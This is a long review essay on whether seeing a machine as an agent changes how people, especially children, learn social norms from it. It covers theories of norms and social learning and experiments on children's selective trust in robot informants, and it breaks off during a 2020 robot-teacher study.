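# Does perceiving a machine as an agent change whether people learn norms from it?

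## Norms, learning and perceived agency

A social norm is an informal rule that the members of a group maintain, such as waiting your turn in a queue or taking off your shoes at the door. Children learn norms from parents, teachers and other children, and adults learn new ones when they change jobs or countries. Robots, voice assistants and chatbots are now part of daily life and often tell people what to do. Psychologists and roboticists have therefore begun to ask whether people learn norms from machines too, and whether they do so more readily when the machine seems to be an agent, something that thinks, chooses and acts on its own intentions.

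This question is easy to confuse with whether machines influence people or get them to obey. Machines can influence people without seeming to be agents, as traffic lights do. A robot with a face and a friendly voice may get more obedience than a metal box would, but without teaching people a rule they keep after the interaction ends.

### What a norm is

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) sorts shared behaviour by people's reasons for it. For example, everyone in a rainy town may carry an umbrella, but each would do so whatever the neighbours did. Bicchieri calls this a custom, and the preference behind it unconditional. Other preferences are conditional on what a person expects of others. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what they think one ought to do. Both concern a reference network,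 which is the group of people whose conduct or opinion matters for the choice. They may live far away.

A rule is a social norm for a group when its members prefer to follow it provided they believe that most of their reference network follows it and that most of the network thinks they ought to. "Prefer" here means only that they would choose to follow the rule, so people can keep a norm for years while disliking it.

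On this account, a machine could affect how people learn norms in two ways. It could be an informant about a human group, since empirical expectations can come from a trusted source as well as from watching people. Or it could count as a member of the reference network, so that its own conduct and approval matter. An informant needs to be accurate, and a search engine might be enough. Perceived agency is more likely to matter for membership, which seems to require more than accuracy, though this is a conjecture.

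Developmental psychologists usually divide norms more simply. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014) separates descriptive norms, which concern what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most of them think one should do. (Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" only for behaviour that people adopt because they believe others do it, such as a fashion, which excludes the umbrellas.) In practice, people infer injunctive norms from descriptive ones. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes a study in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". A machine that only reports what people commonly do may therefore lead its users to think they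 should do the same.

Norms also differ in whether they are conventional, like queuing, which holds because a group settled on it, or moral, like a rule against hitting, which is based on harm, fairness or rights. The psychologist Elliot Turiel built social domain theory on this distinction in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test for it. A child hears about a misdeed and says whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or time. By their fourth birthday, most children judged hitting and stealing to be wrong everywhere, regardless of what the teacher said, but judged chewing gum in class to be wrong only where a rule forbade it.

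Later work has challenged this test for separating moral from conventional norms. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people outside the West treat a much wider range of acts as moral. In *No Fair!*, a recent study of children's views of fairness, most children said that even a conventional breach would still not be okay if a teacher permitted it. Children's behavior supports the distinction better than their answers in that study do. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, review an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when anyone destroyed another's property, but protested at breaches of a game's rules only when the offender belonged to their own group. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds also object when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule,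 but not when the rule is conventional.

If Turiel is right that a child can see for itself that a push hurts, it hardly matters who points this out. Breaking a convention causes no such visible harm, so the child has to take the word of someone with standing in the group. Perceived agency should therefore matter more for learning conventions than for learning basic moral rules.

Judging a robot by a norm is different from learning the norm from it. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Chinese preschoolers decide which humans or robots an oncoming vehicle should spare. When the characters had kept or broken conventions such as queuing, the children rated their own decisions as equally appropriate for humans and robots. When the characters had helped or harmed others, the children thought it more appropriate to save a human wrongdoer than a robot one.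 The difference between the two domains was not statistically significant, and the task did not test whether a child would accept a rule from a robot.

### What would show that someone learned a norm

Compliance is following a source's instructions or example in the moment, without lasting acceptance. Norm learning is coming to believe that something is done, or ought to be done, so that the belief shapes how one later behaves and what one expects of others. The two can look identical while the source is present.

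One way to tell them apart is to remove the source, keep the person in the same group, and see whether the behaviour lasts. The group must stay the same because norms, in Bicchieri's account, are conditional, so a person who has learned a rule may still drop it after moving to a group with other habits.

Another approach is to look for transfer to cases the source never mentioned. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) designed the study in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* partly to test whether children who picked up a local norm from brief exposure would extend it to kinds of behaviour they had not observed.

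The most telling evidence that people are committed to a norm is what they expect of others. According to Jensen and colleagues, a norm has binding force (one ought to follow it) and generality (the "ought" applies to everyone in the practice). People may follow a rule only to avoid punishment, so correcting a stranger who breaks it, when they have nothing at stake, is better evidence of commitment. By age two or three, children protest when a puppet plays a game wrongly, and three-year-olds say things like "This is how it is done!"

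Enforcement is an imperfect measure of norm learning because it may depend on who is watching. Heyes points out that people often pay to punish strangers in laboratory games but seldom do so in natural settings when no one is watching, which suggests that some of them are trying to please or impress the experimenter. A child who corrects a puppet in front of an attentive adult may have a similar motive.

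People can also learn a norm without complying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the prey. They knew the norm of sharing well enough to plan around it, but an experimenter who counted only acts of sharing would have missed that knowledge.

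Learning a fact, a skill or an opinion is also different from learning a norm. A child who hears that a lid sticks unless someone taps it has learned a fact. The child may tap the lid for weeks and even correct others, but those corrections are advice. A child who learns a knot by watching has learned how to tie it, but not whether anyone ought to. An adult who reads a chatbot's case for a fuel tax and then supports the tax has changed what Bicchieri calls a personal normative belief. The adult's belief about what the neighbours expect may not have changed, and that kind of belief is often the one that drives behaviour.

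### What people see when they see an agent

Perceived agency is the degree to which a person believes a machine thinks, chooses and acts on its own intentions, whether or not it does. Designers and experimenters rarely change perceived agency without changing something else. A new face or voice alters humanlikeness, the machine's resemblance to a person. A greeting, a name, eye contact or the word "I" is a social cue, a single feature that invites a social response. People may also come to believe that the machine can feel pain or emotion, which is called perceived experience, or that it is more competent. Some suspect that a human is typing a chatbot's replies, so as far as they know, they are learning from a human. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or mental states to something that is not human, covers several of these at once, so a single score for it is hard to interpret.

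Researchers who study mind perception, or which mental capacities people attribute to others, have grouped some of these parts into broader dimensions. In an influential 2007 proposal, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner described two: agency, which includes self-control and memory, and experience, which includes hunger and pain. In 2017, Kara Weisman and colleagues argued for three: mind (remembering, making choices), heart (love, knowing right from wrong) and body (hunger, tiredness).

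The two schemes do not match exactly. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues sorted 40 capacities into mind, heart and body, mainly by Weisman's results. They put "making choices" under mind, "exercising self-restraint" under heart, and "having intentions" and "having free will" under body, along with getting hungry. Perceived agency is therefore spread across all three categories.

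Their experiment also shows how hard it is to change a machine's perceived agency without changing how people see its other capacities. The 470 American adults, none with expertise in AI, watched a short video that presented language models (the systems behind chatbots) as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated the models' capacities from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating from 2.89 to 3.37, and the other two videos made no reliable difference. Ratings rose for mind, heart and body alike, even for capacities that the video never mentioned.

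In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged 6 to 9 robots that differed only in colour. They described one as able to think and choose, one as having feelings, one as having bodily sensations and, in two of the three studies, one as having none of these. When two robots gave a new object different names, children from about seven and a half favoured the thinking robot over the feeling one. The children showed no preference when they chose which of these two robots to match in giving to needy children. The kind of mind a robot seems to have can therefore matter for one sort of learning and not for another, although the giving was hypothetical and the studies did not test whether children learned a norm.

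Even here, agency was confounded with perceived competence. Children in one of the studies rated the thinking robot's smartness at 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 3, and that of the robot without capacities at 0.79. A child who learns more from the thinking robot may simply be choosing the source that seems smarter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of making sense of a machine. A person can predict a chess computer's next move from its voltages and circuits (the physical stance), from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and asking what such a player would do (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is often the quickest way to a good prediction, and people can take it without believing that the computer has a mind. Someone who says "it wants my queen" may be using shorthand, so everyday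 talk of this kind is weak evidence of perceived agency.

### The causal question

Bicchieri treats causes as matters of what would have happened otherwise, and recommends changing one factor to see whether behaviour follows. The same approach makes the question about machines precise. Let *N* be 1 if a person comes to hold the norm and 0 if not. The effect of perceived agency is

Δ = (average *N* if people see the machine as an agent) − (average *N* if the same people do not),

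with the message and the machine's accuracy the same in both terms. Nobody can meet the machine for the first time in both ways, so researchers assign people at random to one description or the other and compare the groups. An experiment that keeps the message the same and changes only the account of its source is a label experiment.

Random assignment isolates the effect of the label on learning. That effect can be attributed to perceived agency only if the label changed perceived agency without changing perceived competence or anything else that affects learning. The size of the change also matters. Chen and colleagues' companion video changed ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. If a change that small had no effect on learning, the label might simply have been too weak.

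Comparing a robot with a human teacher does not measure Δ, because the human also differs from the robot in body, voice, familiarity, group membership and power to scold, and some learners may see the robot as an agent anyway. If 70% of children learn a rule from a human and 40% learn it from a robot, however the experimenter describes the robot, the gap between human and robot is 30 points but Δ is zero. Now suppose that 40% learn from the human, 40% from the robot described as an agent and 20% from the same robot described as a programmed device. Δ is then 20 points, but an experimenter who tested only the human and the robot described as an agent would find no difference.

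### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a machine in a nursery playroom tells children, "Tap the box before you open it," and nine in ten do. The next day, with the machine gone, the experimenter watches each child with the box, then shows the child that it opens without a tap, and then runs the remaining tests. The percentages below are made up, and each column shows a group in which one kind of learning dominates.

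| Invented results | Learned a fact | Complied | Learned a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps while the machine is present | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Taps the next day, machine gone | 85% | 15% | 80% |
| Taps after seeing the box open untapped | 10% | 5% | 75% |
| Taps a new kind of box in the same playroom | 15% | 5% | 65% |
| Objects when a puppet does not tap | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Thinks the other children expect tapping | 10% | 10% | 70% |

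The groups behave alike in the top row. Children who only complied stop tapping when the machine is absent. Those who learned as a fact that the box needs a tap continue until they discover that it doesn't. The children in the last column never saw the tap as a way to open the box, so this discovery changes little for them, and they still object when the puppet skips the tap.

Suppose next that the experimenter tells 100 children that the machine thinks for itself and another 100 that it plays messages someone stored in it. In the first group 90% tap while the machine is present, against 70% in the second, but in both groups 30% object to the puppet. Perceived agency has then raised compliance by 20 points without raising norm learning by this measure. It could instead raise norm learning and leave compliance unchanged. If 90% of both groups tap at first, and later 60% of the first group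 object to the puppet against 45% of the second, Δ is 15 points. With 100 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 29 points. With 35 in each group, it would be about −8 to 38 points, and the experimenter could not tell whether perceived agency had increased norm learning.

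## What theories of social learning predict

Theories of how people learn from one another differ on whether perceiving a machine as an agent should affect norm learning at all. In some, learners respond to surface features such as a glance or a greeting, whatever they believe about the mind behind them. In others, learners first consider how much the source knows, whether they want it to like them, or whether it belongs to the group whose rules they are learning. Psychologists developed most of these theories to explain learning from people, so applying them to machines takes some extrapolation.

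### Computers Are Social Actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues at Stanford found that people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. For example, users preferred a computer that flattered them, and they thought one with a female voice knew more about relationships. This work led to the theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, trace the effect to evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so brains could safely respond to social behaviour without checking its source. When a computer gives a social cue, users respond in the same way and apply the rule they would use with a human. They can stop themselves by remembering that it is only a machine, but this takes effort, and they seldom manage it when tired or distracted. Users don't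 have to believe that the computer has a mind to respond this way. Reeves and Nass regard anthropomorphism, in the sense of mistaking an object for a human, as rare, and it plays no part in their explanation.

The theory does not cover every device, and a stapler with googly eyes, for example, falls outside it. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) take two conditions from Nass's papers. The machine must offer enough social cues, though nobody has established how many are enough, and the user must see it as the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. The second condition makes the theory depend slightly on perceived agency after all, because something that originates messages already seems to act for itself.

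CASA therefore predicts that a greeting or a voice will increase learning, and that telling people the machine thinks for itself will add nothing as long as they already treat it as the source. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) similarly predicts that people's responses to a language model should depend on its fluency and responsiveness, whatever they believe about it. An experiment in which changing only the machine's description changed learning would count against both predictions. But CASA was a theory about norms that people already have. Someone who is polite to a computer learned politeness from other people. CASA predicts norm learning only if we also assume that social cues trigger habits of learning, such as taking a teacher's word for how things are done.

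A larger experiment did not reproduce the best-known CASA result. In the original 1994 experiment, students took a lesson from a text-only computer that praised its own teaching, then rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and got 5.7 in both groups. The original gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, whereas Heyselaar's data are compatible with a gap of at most about 0.4 in either direction.

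Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in 1994 and no longer is. Heyselaar also notes that today's participants may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both computers. The original result, from twenty students, may also have been inflated. The replication cannot separate these explanations, and it tested only one social rule on a machine with hardly any social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the replication's result but still expects CASA to hold for chatbots, which are newer and offer richer cues. If the original effect depended on novelty, though, it should fade for chatbots too.

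Gambino and colleagues had already proposed a revision in which people who have spent years with devices develop scripts for dealing with them, and apply these as automatically as their scripts for dealing with humans. Someone used to asking a voice assistant for the weather might accept facts from it without thinking and ignore its manners. The revision explains many awkward findings, but a researcher can attribute almost any difference between how people treat humans and machines to a script. To make the revision testable, researchers have to specify the script in advance, for instance by predicting how experienced users will differ from novices.

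The wider evidence is mixed. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. People attributed much less agency to the machines and treated them less generously, but relied on them and aligned their behaviour with them about as much as with humans. The original CASA theory predicts the equal alignment but not the lower generosity. Alignment here includes moving in time with a partner, which is quite different from learning a rule. Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier meta-analysis in which virtual characters controlled by humans influenced people more than computer-controlled ones did, although that analysis pooled very different kinds of response.

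### Natural pedagogy

Young children have to learn many things whose purpose they cannot see, such as how to hold a spoon or what a strange tool is for. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that adults signal when they are teaching such things, and that infants are born ready to respond to these signals. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three: eye contact, turn-taking responses to the infant, and the sing-song voice adults use with babies.

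According to *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015), the infant first recognizes from the signal that someone is addressing it. It then expects this person to refer to something and looks for what that is. Finally, it takes the message to be about the whole kind of thing, so it learns, for example, what a kind of tool is for, and not merely what this adult did with one. In an experiment described in *Social cognition*, infants readily learned to turn on a light by touching a box with their heads, as an adult had done, if the adult made eye contact first, but hardly any did so without eye contact.

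Infants can recognise these teaching signals without working out what the teacher is thinking, so a robot that looks at a child and waits its turn should teach better than the same robot with its gaze averted. Describing the robot as a thinker should add little. However, the theory concerns infants and does not establish whether an older child who believes that a device cannot mean anything would discount its gaze. Teaching signals are also hard to separate from perceived agency, because they may create it. Macrine cites evidence that infants treat even objects with no human features as agents if the objects take turns as in a conversation.

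If a flash of light improved infants' learning as much as eye contact does, attention would be the simpler explanation. *The cultural evolution of teaching* argues that the evidence for an inborn readiness to be taught is unsound, partly because infants do not consistently prefer direct gaze to averted gaze. This criticism concerns what is inborn more than whether eye contact improves learning. A more important gap for the study of norms is that signals such as eye contact do not distinguish conventions from other shared knowledge about kinds. The same signals accompany "berries like this are safe" and "forks like this go on the left", though only the second is a convention.

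### Epistemic vigilance

People who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that humans therefore mentally check what others tell them, a process they named epistemic vigilance. Listeners work out what a speaker means, compare it with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, often by recalling whether the speaker's earlier claims were true. They accept the message if it passes these checks and otherwise doubt or reject it.

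On this theory, perceived agency matters only if it changes how competent or honest a machine seems, and it can raise one while lowering the other. A machine that appears to think may also appear smarter, as the thinking robot did to the children in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's studies. But only something with intentions can mean to deceive, so learners have no reason to suspect deliberate deceit from a machine that seems to have none. It would count against the theory if learners preferred the apparent agent even when they rated both machines as equally competent and honest, or if they kept believing a friendly robot with a record of mistakes.

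The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found that people relied about equally on humans and machines that performed equally well, which fits the theory. But people also rated the machines as less competent, which should have reduced their reliance under the theory. The two averages came from different studies, so the conflict may not be real.

A competent source of a convention is one that knows the group's customs. A child can test a claim about a lid by lifting it but can't test a seating rule that way, so a confident machine could mislead the child about a custom for longer than about a fact. If Turiel is right about basic moral rules, the source's track record should matter less for those.

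### Why children copy useless steps

Children often overimitate, meaning they copy actions that plainly do nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Overimitation appears in very different cultures and increases over the preschool years. Researchers who study norms are interested in it because many conventions also consist of steps with no practical use.

The causal explanation is that children who watch an adult act deliberately think every step is necessary for the result. In one set of experiments, they kept copying even after an experimenter told them to leave out anything silly, and even when the extra steps could make them lose a game. The affiliation explanation is that children know the tap is useless and copy it to be like the adult, or to be liked. They do copy more from someone who responds to them warmly, and less once that person has left. The normative explanation is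 that children know the tap does not open the box but see it as part of an activity with its own rules, as footballers move the ball with their feet although hands would be easier.

All three explanations predict copying, so copying alone is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, looked instead at how children react when someone else leaves the step out. An adult showed 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds a useless action followed by a useful one. For some children, the adult first showed the effect, such as a ringing bell, and then presented the whole sequence as a game with an invented name, "daxing". For the others, the adult described the sequence as ringing the bells, which was its goal. Both groups often copied the useless action. A puppet then played twice, once with that action and once without.

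The children protested only when the puppet left the action out, and they protested more after "daxing". Children who only wanted to be like the adult would have had no reason to object, and neither would children who had mistaken the action for a cause, because they would have seen the puppet succeed without it.

In a follow-up, *Over-imitation is not automatic*, Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) asked children either to "dax" or to reach the goal, such as finishing a puzzle. The children copied the useless step less when asked to reach the goal, and in a second study they criticised a puppet less for omitting it. They had treated the step as part of a particular activity, much as touching the ball is wrong in football but not in handball.

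Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins (2014), in *The Perpetuation of Ritualistic Actions*, found that four-year-olds copied useless actions even when they were opening a box for a second adult who had not seen the demonstration. They left the actions out only when the second adult had a clear practical goal. Nielsen and colleagues compare the copying to ritual. In their account, children take the action as "how it is done here" and perform it to show that they belong. On this view, explanations based on affiliation and norms are compatible, since following a group's rules is one way of joining it.

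The explanations also make different predictions when the demonstrator is a machine. If the causal explanation is right, children copy only movements that look deliberate, so perceiving the machine as an agent should increase copying. But the child would learn a false causal belief, not a norm. If affiliation drives copying, copying should depend more on whether the child likes the robot and thinks it has feelings, and it should decline after the robot leaves. The normative explanation requires the child to see the robot as playing a game with rules. If describing a robot as an agent increased copying but never protest against rule-breaking, that would suggest that perceived agency works through causal beliefs or affiliation, not by teaching norms.

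### Heyes's challenge

Heyes doubts that even protest shows a young child has grasped a rule, and thinks ordinary learning can explain the child's behaviour. Psychologists who favour the normative explanation think children readily infer a norm from a single action, but an adult who does something once gives no evidence of what a group does or approves of.

On Heyes's account, children copy because adults have often rewarded copying and because repeating what they have just seen produces a familiar result. When a puppet does something else, the child is unpleasantly surprised and expects to miss out on the usual approval. Many children of this age have learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what others do, so they use them to bring the familiar action back. They can do all this without needing to think about what anyone ought to do. Such thoughts come later, largely through conversation,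 as children begin to represent what other people expect of them.

Heyes proposes a test in which, before the experiment, an adult rewards children for doing the opposite of what adults do. If reward and familiarity drive protest, the children should then object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If they have understood a rule, the training should make little difference.

The 2015 experiments are some evidence against Heyes's view. Children protested less at the puppet's shortcut when someone had asked it to reach the goal than when someone had asked it to dax. The shortcut was equally new to them in both cases, so familiarity with the action alone cannot explain the difference. A learned association between the word "daxing" and the whole sequence could still explain it.

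If Heyes is right, a machine that shows young children an action often enough and rewards them for copying it should produce both copying and protest, whether or not it seems to have a mind. A humanlike machine would do better only to the extent that children find its smiles and praise more rewarding. Perceived agency should begin to matter in middle childhood, if children think the machine expects something of them. It would count against Heyes if three-year-olds with the same exposure and rewards protested more after hearing that the machine had chosen the action itself.

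### Whose conduct counts

If norms rest on what people expect of a reference network, as in Bicchieri's account, then it matters whose conduct a learner is watching. This suggests an argument that machines can teach norms only by talking about them:

1. To learn a group's norm is to form beliefs about what its members do and what they think one ought to do.
2. An individual's conduct is evidence for those beliefs only if the individual belongs to the group.
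3. The learner does not regard the machine as a member.
4. So the machine's own conduct gives the learner no evidence of the norm.
5. A report has only to be accurate, and outsiders can give accurate reports.
6. So the machine can teach the norm by report but not by example.

The second premise is too strong. A guide dog that stops at every kerb belongs to no group of pedestrians, but its behaviour shows what its trainers wanted. A machine's behaviour can likewise reveal something about the people who built it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether computer users respond to the computer itself or to a programmer they imagine behind it. A learner who responds to an imagined programmer might treat the machine's conduct as a clue to the programmer's norms. The premise can be weakened to say that a member's conduct is an instance of what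 the group does, while an outsider's is at most a sign of it, and only if members shaped that conduct.

Suppose a housing cooperative installs an assistant in its shared kitchen and lets it speak for the residents. It tells a newcomer, "We rinse our cups before we put them on the rack." The newcomer could learn as much from a notice the residents had signed, because what matters is the residents' authorisation and the message's accuracy. Perceived agency should therefore make no difference, even though the "we" makes the assistant sound like a resident.

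Now suppose the assistant says nothing and its robot arm rinses every cup. If the newcomer thinks the residents programmed the arm, the rinsing is weak evidence of what they want, because they may only have wanted clean cups. If the manufacturer chose the setting, the newcomer can't learn anything about the residents from it.

The third premise could also fail if the residents treated the assistant as a member of the group and not just its spokesman. They might blame it when it skips a cup and accept its complaints when they skip one. Its conduct would then be part of what the group does, and the newcomer would have reason to care about its disapproval. Blame makes most sense for something that could have chosen otherwise, so perceived agency should matter here.

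It is unclear what would persuade people that a machine is a member of their group. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert, then discussed them with a computer that had ranked them differently. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" had no detectable effect. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates and moved their rankings closer to its own. The shared evaluation seems to have mattered more than the team name, although the students were judging facts, not norms. Heyes also cites games in which adults learned new norms from robots, but those robots were players themselves.

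The reference-group argument would be wrong about how people learn if newcomers picked up the residents' norm from the silent arm even though they knew that no resident had any say in what it did. Young children may well do something like this, given how quickly they objected when someone broke the rules of a game that one unfamiliar adult had shown them.

The theories differ most clearly over conventions. Their predictions for moral norms are the least certain, because few of them address such norms directly.

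| Theory | Feature that should matter | Facts | Conventions | Moral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers Are Social Actors | Social cues, whatever the user believes | More cues, more learning | Same | Same, unless the user stops to reflect |
| Natural pedagogy | Eye contact, turn-taking, direct address | Large effect for facts about kinds | Large effect | Small effect where harm is visible |
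| Epistemic vigilance | Competence and honesty | Record decides | Knowledge of the group decides | Learner's own judgement counts for more |
| Overimitation: causal | Movements that look deliberate | False beliefs about what works | No norm learned | No norm learned |
| Overimitation: affiliation | Wish to be like the machine, or liked by it | Little effect | Copying, mostly while it is present | Little lasting effect |
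| Overimitation: normative | Action presented as an activity with rules | Little effect | Lasting rule, with protest | No clear prediction |
| Heyes | Repetition, reward and familiarity | Learned by these means | Same; agency matters only later | Same; agency matters only later |
| Reference group | Membership of the group | Only accuracy matters | Outsiders teach by report, members also by example | Membership matters less where harm is visible |

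## Experiments on whom children believe

Children can't check most of what they hear, so what they learn depends heavily on whom they believe. Psychologists study this by having two people disagree in front of a child, and in the past decade they have begun to replace one or both people with robots. Most of these experiments are about the names of objects, so they bear on norms only indirectly, but several also record how much of a mind the children think the robot has.

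### The selective trust design

Selective trust is a child's choice of whom to believe when two informants disagree. In the classic experiment, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then disagree about something new, and the child tends to believe the one who was right before. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) report in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* that children do this robustly from about age four, while the few studies of infants and toddlers have mixed results.

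In a 2023 experiment by Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues, described in The New Daily (2023), preschoolers saw Nao, a small humanoid robot, sitting beside a young woman. The robot named familiar things correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. The two then gave different nonsense names, such as "fep" and "dax", to things the children didn't know, including the top of a turkey baster. The children had to say what each thing was called.

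If the children had no preference, they would choose each informant about half the time. Many experimenters also let the child choose whom to ask before either informant answers.

Experiments that pair an accurate robot with an inaccurate one test whether children keep track of how accurate a machine has been, while those that pair a robot with an equally accurate person test whether children favour one kind of informant. To isolate perceived agency, experimenters would have to pair two machines that differ only in how much they seem to think and choose, and few have tried this.

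### When a robot competes with a person

Huang (2023) reports in *Preschoolers and competent robot* that five-year-olds in Baumann's experiment preferred to learn from the accurate robot, while three-year-olds had no preference. The researchers got similar results with a truck-shaped robot, so the robot does not seem to have needed a humanlike body for the older children to believe it.

Children do not seem to need speech to decide whom to believe. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) tested preschoolers with informants that only gestured. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot even though it showed minimal agency. The source is a short conference abstract without sample sizes or percentages,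 so the size of the change with age is unclear. The result suggests that five-year-olds can believe a machine that hardly seems to be an agent, though they might believe it more readily if it seemed more like one.

Experiments with a single informant help explain the three-year-olds' hesitation. In *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow showed 120 children aged three and a half to five and a half either a robot or a human. The children rejected new names from a robot that had been wrong before, but did not reject them from a human who had been wrong before. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, only the younger children were more lenient towards the human.

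Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found much the same with 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average. Each child met an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted voice assistants and robots based on how accurate they had been, but generally trusted humans, even inaccurate ones.

A three-year-old in Baumann's experiment may therefore have had a reason to believe each of them. The robot had the better record, but the woman was a person, and young children are inclined to believe people. If these two influences are about equally strong, the group shows no preference.

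This advantage for humans may not appear when the human makes no mistakes. In 2024 Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot. For some children both were accurate, and for others only the human or only the robot was. When one informant had been wrong, the children preferred the other. When both had been right, they tended to prefer the robot. Dolan (2024) adds in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that this tendency was stronger among younger children, while older ones increasingly preferred the human.

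The children in this experiment also tended to prefer the robot socially, for example as a friend or a teacher. Yet they thought that an unreliable human acted on purpose and an unreliable robot did not. So they favoured the informant to which they attributed less intention, at least when it made mistakes. This is hard to explain if children believe machines to the extent that they see them as agents.

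In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 played a word-guessing game over a video call, each with only one partner, a recording of either a Nao robot or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object, the child chose a name, and the game revealed the correct one. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, some partners admitted a mistake, some also apologised, and some gloated, "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

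In the first round, 61.9% of the children followed the robot and 60.7% followed the woman, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. With 84 children per partner, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −14 to 16 points, which rules out a large initial preference for either partner but not a modest one.

Most children still followed their partner after one error. After two errors, only 7% followed the woman who gloated, compared with 25% to 43% in the other five groups. Children were then less likely to follow a partner who gloated than one who admitted a mistake, averaged over human and robot partners. They also more often said that the gloating partner had meant harm, so some children seem to have treated the robot as if it had motives.

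Older children followed both partners less often than younger ones did. They were also quicker to stop following a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising. When the partner apologised, older children were more likely to follow the robot than the woman, with odds about three times as high, although the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 10. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may dismiss a person's apology as good manners but take a robot's as sincere. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so the result needs repeating.

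The researchers then had 168 adults play the same game. About 80% followed their partner in the first round, whether it was the robot or the woman. Once the errors began, the adults lost less trust in their partner than the six- and seven-year-olds had, and they lost no more trust in a gloating partner than in an apologetic one. The adults played without supervision, though, and may have cared less about the answers.

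### Do children trust a robot more if they think it has a mind?

The next experiments bear more directly on perceived agency, because researchers varied how socially a robot behaved or asked children what they thought of its mind.

In *Young children treat robots as informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016) introduced 17 children aged 3 to 5 to two furry robots, one green and one yellow, both controlled by human operators. One robot looked at whoever was speaking, as an attentive listener would. The other moved about as much but at random times, and looked in random directions unless it was talking. Neither robot had a record of being right or wrong.

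When an unfamiliar animal appeared, 14 of the 17 children chose to ask the attentive robot what the animal was called. The two robots then gave different names. Eleven children accepted the attentive robot's name, three accepted the other's and three accepted neither. If the 14 children who accepted a name had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Some children may also have accepted a robot's name because they had just chosen to ask that robot.

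Greater liking for the attentive robot does not explain the result. The children gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers, and most wanted to play with both again. They also remembered about as many facts from each, so the attentive robot does not seem to have been easier to follow. But Breazeal and colleagues did not ask what the children thought about the robots' minds, and natural pedagogy, the theory that children respond to signals such as eye contact and turn-taking, explains the result as well as perceived agency does.

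In 2020 Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman published two experiments in which they asked children how they perceived the machines. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes both. In the first, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. One robot named familiar objects correctly and the other named them wrongly. Both then named unfamiliar objects. Afterwards the children said how much they thought the robots could, for example, think for themselves, choose to move or feel pain.

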